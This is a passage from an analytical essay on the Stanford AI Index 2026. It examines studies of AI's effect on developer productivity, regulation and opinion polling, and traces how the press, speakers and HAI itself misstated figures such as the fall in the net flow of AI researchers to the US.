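*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on the large open-source projects in the study for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use generative AI. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, and they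 usually chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%. The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used tools from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn that it does not mean AI is unhelpful in other settings. More generally, people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

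METR ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, although Perrault said that it had wanted to repeat the study but did not because it could not find enough programmers willing to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

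METR considers these numbers unreliable, for much the same reason Perrault gave. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, so the true time saving was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made the problem worse.

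A survey avoids this difficulty but again relies on self-assessment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. Their median answers were that it made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gain in value may be smaller because people use AI for extra, less important tasks, such as building a nonessential dashboard. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

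Evidence on whole economies is no clearer. American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and Brynjolfsson thinks this may be the start of gains from AI after a costly period of adjustment. But a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries found wide adoption and little effect on productivity so far. One year of high growth could have many causes, and it will take several more years of data to distinguish between these accounts.

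### Laws and regulations

AI laws and regulations have become more common. Legislatures in the countries the Index surveyed passed one law mentioning AI in 2016 and 18 in 2021, according to Wright. Wald told the Council on Foreign Relations that US federal agencies introduced 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, more than double the number in 2023. He also said that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries had risen by 21.3% in a year and ninefold since 2016.

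Such counts show how much attention lawmakers pay to AI and help identify when a subject becomes politically important, but they do not measure how strict the rules are. A law that funds AI research adds as much to the total as one that bans a use of AI or one that repeals existing restrictions. Mentions are even weaker evidence of strictness, since a legislator who argues against regulation also has to mention AI.

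The 2026 account shows that government activity on AI does not always mean more regulation. The first prohibitions under the European Union's AI Act took effect in 2025, and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed national AI laws. The United States moved towards deregulation, and in December 2025 an executive order sought to limit AI laws made by individual states.

Sajadieh also told Brookings that more than half of new national AI strategies came from countries that had never had one before. Most of these were developing countries. Stanford HAI cautions that the data show only whether a government has published a strategy, and many governments still lack the capacity to carry one out. Such counts also may not reflect changes in what policymakers debate. Wald recalled that in 2023 and 2024 policymakers spent an enormous amount of time discussing how much training compute should trigger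 regulation, but by 2026 they hardly talked about it.

### Public opinion

In the 2025 edition, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI products and services did more good than harm. A year later it was 84% and 38%, figures that Wald said he kept repeating to himself.

The polling firm Ipsos collects these answers, mostly through online panels of about 500 or 1,000 people in each country. It asks whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the one-point changes are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The longer trends Wald described in 2025, such as rises of 10 points in Germany and France since 2022, are more convincing.

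Ipsos considers its samples in the United States, Canada and much of Europe representative of adults under 75, but its respondents in China, Indonesia and Thailand, which have some of the highest scores, are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The Chinese figure therefore mainly describes people well placed to benefit from AI. This difference in sampling probably exaggerates the gap between China and the United States, though 46 points is too large to dismiss as a sampling problem.

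The speakers offered two possible explanations, which the survey does not test. Landay suggested that where doctors are scarce, people may welcome an AI doctor that is right 80% of the time, while Americans would reject it. Wald blamed press coverage that presents AI either as a cure for everything or as a threat to human survival.

Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. People may lack that trust because they expect too much regulation or because they expect too little, so the figure doesn't show what policy they want.

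Experts and the public differ as widely in their views of AI as countries do. In the 2026 edition, 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. These figures come from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults and about 1,000 AI experts working in the United States. Pew found the experts through AI conferences, so they have built careers on AI and are not specialists in employment. They may understand what AI can do better than the public does, but this does not qualify them to judge who will lose work because of it.

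## How the findings reach the press and governments

Few people who hear a finding from the AI Index have read the report. HAI condenses each edition into chapter highlights, a list of top takeaways, a news article and a set of slides, and reporters and officials often work from these shorter versions. A figure can lose its unit, starting date or country as it is repeated, and HAI itself makes some of these mistakes.

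### What the press reports

In 2026 many stories led with China. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) appeared in Fortune three days after the report's release. It opens with the narrow gap between the top American and Chinese models, then moves on to robots, electricity supply and the falling number of AI researchers moving to the United States. It quotes HAI's written summary but none of the speakers who had appeared at Brookings the day before. The Next Web (2026) also led with the gap between the two countries, and Quartz put it first in a list of findings.

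AI News (2026) complained that most coverage had skipped the sections on safety, though its own article also began with the American lead over China. The complaint is only partly fair, because The Decoder put safety in its headline, *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. None of these articles leads with science, medicine or education, which fill three of the report's nine chapters.

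Outlets elsewhere focus on their own country's results. In India, ThePrint reported that AI skills appear on Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average, but that the country loses more AI talent than any other in the dataset. HAI released an official Chinese edition in September, and 毛 (2026), in *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》*, summarized it for a Chinese business newspaper. The article also mentions the small gap between the two countries' models, but its main theme is that competition has moved from models to infrastructure and institutions, with chips, energy and water as the bottlenecks.

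The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum has long favored charts, with articles such as "15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021". For the 2023 article, Perry interviewed Perrault about a survey in which 73% of respondents expected AI to bring revolutionary social change soon and 36% thought it could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. Perrault said that most respondents knew the subject, but that their answers were about a year old and might have changed with recent progress in language models. A reporter who relied only on the takeaways could easily have missed that caution.

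Articles based on the launch events are rarer. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* covers the Brookings event for the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. He chose findings that matter to those readers, such as 17% growth in AI governance roles and a fall from 24% to 11% in the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies. He also explained Tabassi's argument about the difficulty of testing AI agents and noted that she sits on the Index's steering committee. He left out the fall in researchers moving to the United States, although several speakers had stressed it.

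Press coverage of the Index usually focuses on competition with China, jobs, safety and public distrust. It does not fit Wald's complaint, made at Brookings, that a click-driven American press treats AI either as "fairy dust" that fixes everything or as a killer. But these articles summarize a statistical report, so they are weak evidence of how the press covers AI in general.

### The fall in researchers moving to the United States

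The figure that changed most in 2026 came from Zeki, a British company that tracks leading AI researchers and engineers. A year earlier, Zeki Data (2025) had publicized a chart of "net flows" of top AI talent in the United States, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. Stanford HAI uses the same measure in the body of the 2026 report. The 12-month average for the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

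In its list of takeaways, HAI instead says that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers are "moving to the U.S." than in 2017, and that the number fell by 80% in the last year. That sounds like a count of arrivals, but a net flow can fall even if arrivals stay the same. If 1,000 researchers arrive each year and the number leaving rises from 800 to 960, the net gain falls from 200 to 40, a drop of 80%.

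The numbers of people are also small. The published values for other countries are all multiples of one-twelfth, which is consistent with Zeki counting people each month and averaging the counts over a year. If so, an average of 26 a month would mean a net gain of about 312 people in 2025, compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that HAI lists for the United States. India's net loss of 16.9 a month, which ThePrint called a "brain drain", would be about 200 people a year.

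At Brookings, Sajadieh said that the number had dropped about 89% since 2017 and that "80% of that decline has been in the last year alone". Her version means that four-fifths of the fall since 2017 took place between 2024 and 2025, whereas the written takeaway means that the flow itself fell by 80% in that year. A machine-generated summary of her Stanford seminar in May put the entire 89% drop in one year. The table shows what each version implies if the flow in 2017 was 100.

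| Version | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written takeaway: down 80% in the last year | 100 | 55 | 11 |
| Brookings: 80% of the decline in the last year | 100 | about 82 | 11 |
| Machine summary: the whole 89% in one year | 100 | 100 | 11 |

According to the written version, about half of the fall since 2017 happened in the last year. Sajadieh was not the first to misread it. Virtual Uncle's *Stanford's 2026 AI Report Card Is Out and Nobody Looks Great*, a blog post from the day before the Brookings event, placed 80% "of that drop" in one year. The mistake is easy to make because the takeaway gives "an 80% decline" directly after an 89% one.

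Other writers changed the sentence in other ways. In HAI's own news article, Lynch changed the researchers and developers to "AI scholars" and wrote that the decline was "accelerating, down 80%". In Fortune, Rogelberg combined the two parts and wrote that the decline was "accelerating 80%", which would describe the rate of change, not the flow. She also wrote that it was happening "precipitously". Nine days later, Bowling (2026), in *AI Researchers Are Leaving the U.S*, repeated the "80% of that decline" version and told small businesses in Appalachia that Stanford's report calls the drop "precipitous". The report's migration passages do not use that word, so Bowling may have taken it from Fortune or from an article based on it.

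The net flow was higher in 2022 than in 2017. Working back from HAI's percentages, it was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the fall from the 2022 peak happened before 2025. That year's changes in American immigration and science policy therefore probably don't explain most of the fall. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), an article about Zeki's earlier report, also dated the start of the decline to late 2022. It attributed the decline to cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large corporations, and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries. Of these causes, only the funding cuts are American government policy.

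The Brookings speakers discussed the figure mainly as an immigration problem. Perrault, himself an immigrant, described turning brilliant people away from the United States as "shooting ourselves in the foot." Patnaik called the drop very significant and asked Wald whether such information reached policymakers in Washington. The net figure cannot show how many people the country turned away, because it does not separate them from people who left or never applied, though the concern may still be justified.

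### Other figures that changed

Sajadieh also told the Brookings audience that "global private investment" had reached around $286 billion. That was the American total, and the worldwide figure was $344.7 billion. She probably misspoke, since she went on to compare the $286 billion with "the next country". Virtual Uncle made a bigger error by overstating private investment at $581.7 billion, which is the total for corporate investment.

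Wald made two similar slips at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025. He said that American regulators had approved 223 AI-enabled medical devices in 2023 and that this was "just up six from 2015". The 2025 edition says the number was up from six, a 37-fold increase, whereas his wording implied an increase of less than 3%. He also said that industry's share of notable AI models, about 90%, was "up 60 percent since 2023". It was up from about 60%, a rise of roughly 30 percentage points. He dropped the word "from" both times, and listeners could not have detected the errors without the report.

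Some errors involve percentages. Quartz gave the American lead over China on Arena as 2.7 percentage points, but the lead is 2.7% of a rating. The Decoder wrote that performance on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had jumped "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Those figures are percentages of the human baseline, not of tasks solved. The Chinese article kept the comparison with the human baseline.

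The Next Web said in its article on the Index that the European Union's AI Act had "entered full enforcement in January 2026". But HAI says only that the first prohibitions took effect in 2025. Most of the law's remaining provisions were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest.

HAI's news article has mistakes too. It gives AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates as 54%, while the report gives 64%. It also cites $912 billion from government guidance funds to show how much Chinese public money is missing from the investment comparison, but that sum covers all industries. The report's estimate for AI companies is $184 billion.

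HAI also changed the report after publication. The first release of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) chapter counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. The revised report has 59 and 35, because it uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 22 April instead of 12 February. Fortune and Quartz both published the original figures, so a reader who checks their articles against the current version would think they had made a mistake.

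Another change corrected a tenfold error. The original chapter estimated that running GPT-4o for a year might use more water than 12 million people need for drinking, and the revised report gives the figure as 1.2 million. Lynch's article also gave 12 million at first. It now has the lower number but still carries the date 13 April and doesn't note the correction, so anyone who copied the first figure is unlikely to learn that it was wrong.

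### Use by legislators and international bodies

HAI published a separate summary of the 2025 edition for policymakers, and the team briefs agencies and legislators directly. Wald told the Brookings audience that as HAI's policy director he had spent much of his time correcting misinformation. He said elected officials would tell him they had learned about AI from someone's Substack newsletter, without proper citations.

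HAI also runs an AI training course, which it calls a boot camp, for congressional staff. It held the first one in 2019, stopped during the pandemic and started again in 2022. Staff from both parties travel to Stanford, where researchers from several disciplines teach them for up to 72 hours, the longest stay that congressional ethics rules allow. Wald thinks policymakers' questions have become much more sophisticated since the years before ChatGPT, when he found interest on Capitol Hill but little depth. The course may have contributed, but another reason is that most of these people can now use AI themselves.

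In 2025 Wald told the Council on Foreign Relations that government reports and international bodies cite the Index extensively. He named the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, NATO, the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) and the World Bank. One recent example from the UN system is United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, which introduces the Index as an "unbiased picture" of the field and summarizes it for researchers, policymakers and the general public.

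This confirms that people in such bodies read the Index, but not that it influences their decisions. The university does research and teaching, and does not make UN policy. The OECD is also linked to the Index through Jack Clark, who is listed on the 2026 committee with affiliations to Anthropic and the OECD. A law or budget that relied on a particular figure would be stronger evidence of influence, but Wald did not mention one at either event.

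### Criticism of the Index

Some people who work on data policy fault the Index for not measuring access to data. They warn of a "data winter", in which companies and governments close off data that researchers and public bodies need. The 2026 edition cites a projection that developers could run out of text to train on between 2026 and 2032, and it tracks the size of training datasets and how many developers have stopped disclosing it. But these measures mostly concern the supply of data to AI companies. They would not show whether a university could still get data from a social media platform, or a health ministry from its own hospitals.

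At Brookings, an economist in the audience who had followed the Index since it began said that its statistics lacked a framework connecting productivity, tasks and occupations. Raghavan agreed that researchers were still struggling with this, partly because many existing frameworks measure AI on single tasks, while real work involves many steps. Perrault said that the economic research in the Index was much more sophisticated than in the early years, but credited the economists who had done it. This is a reasonable defense, since the report mainly collects other people's results, but it means that readers have to reconcile conflicting studies themselves.

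The Index depends heavily on companies for its data, and some of them have an interest in the results. Microsoft owns both LinkedIn and GitHub, McKinsey advises businesses on adopting AI, and Zeki sells information about the talent whose movements it reports. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, HAI acknowledges that organizations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data in the field, and presents the Index as the neutral alternative. Using several suppliers and publishing the data behind the charts does help. For example, anyone can see that the migration chart shows a net flow and correct the takeaway. But outsiders cannot check how Zeki decided who had moved or who counted as top talent.

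Quartz raised the question of independence directly, noting that Google and OpenAI support the report and that people who work at AI companies helped to write it. Of the 18 members of the 2026 steering committee, all of whom HAI names as authors in its suggested citation, four list an AI developer among their affiliations:

- Jack Clark, Anthropic
- James Manyika, Google
- Juan Carlos Niebles, Salesforce
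- Yoav Shoham, AI21 Labs

None lists OpenAI.

Wald answered at Brookings that the Index team works in an academic setting, tries to be as objective as possible and does not have the financial interests of the leading AI companies. That is true of most of the committee but not of these four. The better defense is that they have little control over the results that matter most to their employers. Epoch AI selects the notable models, Arena's visitors decide the ratings, and HAI does not list Clark as a contributor to any chapter, including the one in which Anthropic's model comes first. The report also contains findings that AI companies are unlikely to welcome, such as their declining transparency.

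Editorial choices are harder to defend in this way. Shoham and Niebles both contributed to the chapter on technical performance, whose timeline of significant model releases includes AI21 Labs alongside much larger developers such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI21 Labs may well deserve its place, but HAI could avoid the question by saying who chose the models and whether committee members took part in decisions about their own companies.

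Universities have interests too. Wald followed his remarks on objectivity with a call for more support for academic AI research, and at the Council on Foreign Relations he called industry's 90% share of AI models a finding "very much at home to us in academia". Landay argued at the same event that universities need more computing power and foreign students. They may be right, but HAI would benefit from both, and the figures on industry's dominance and on researchers moving to the United States are among its best arguments.
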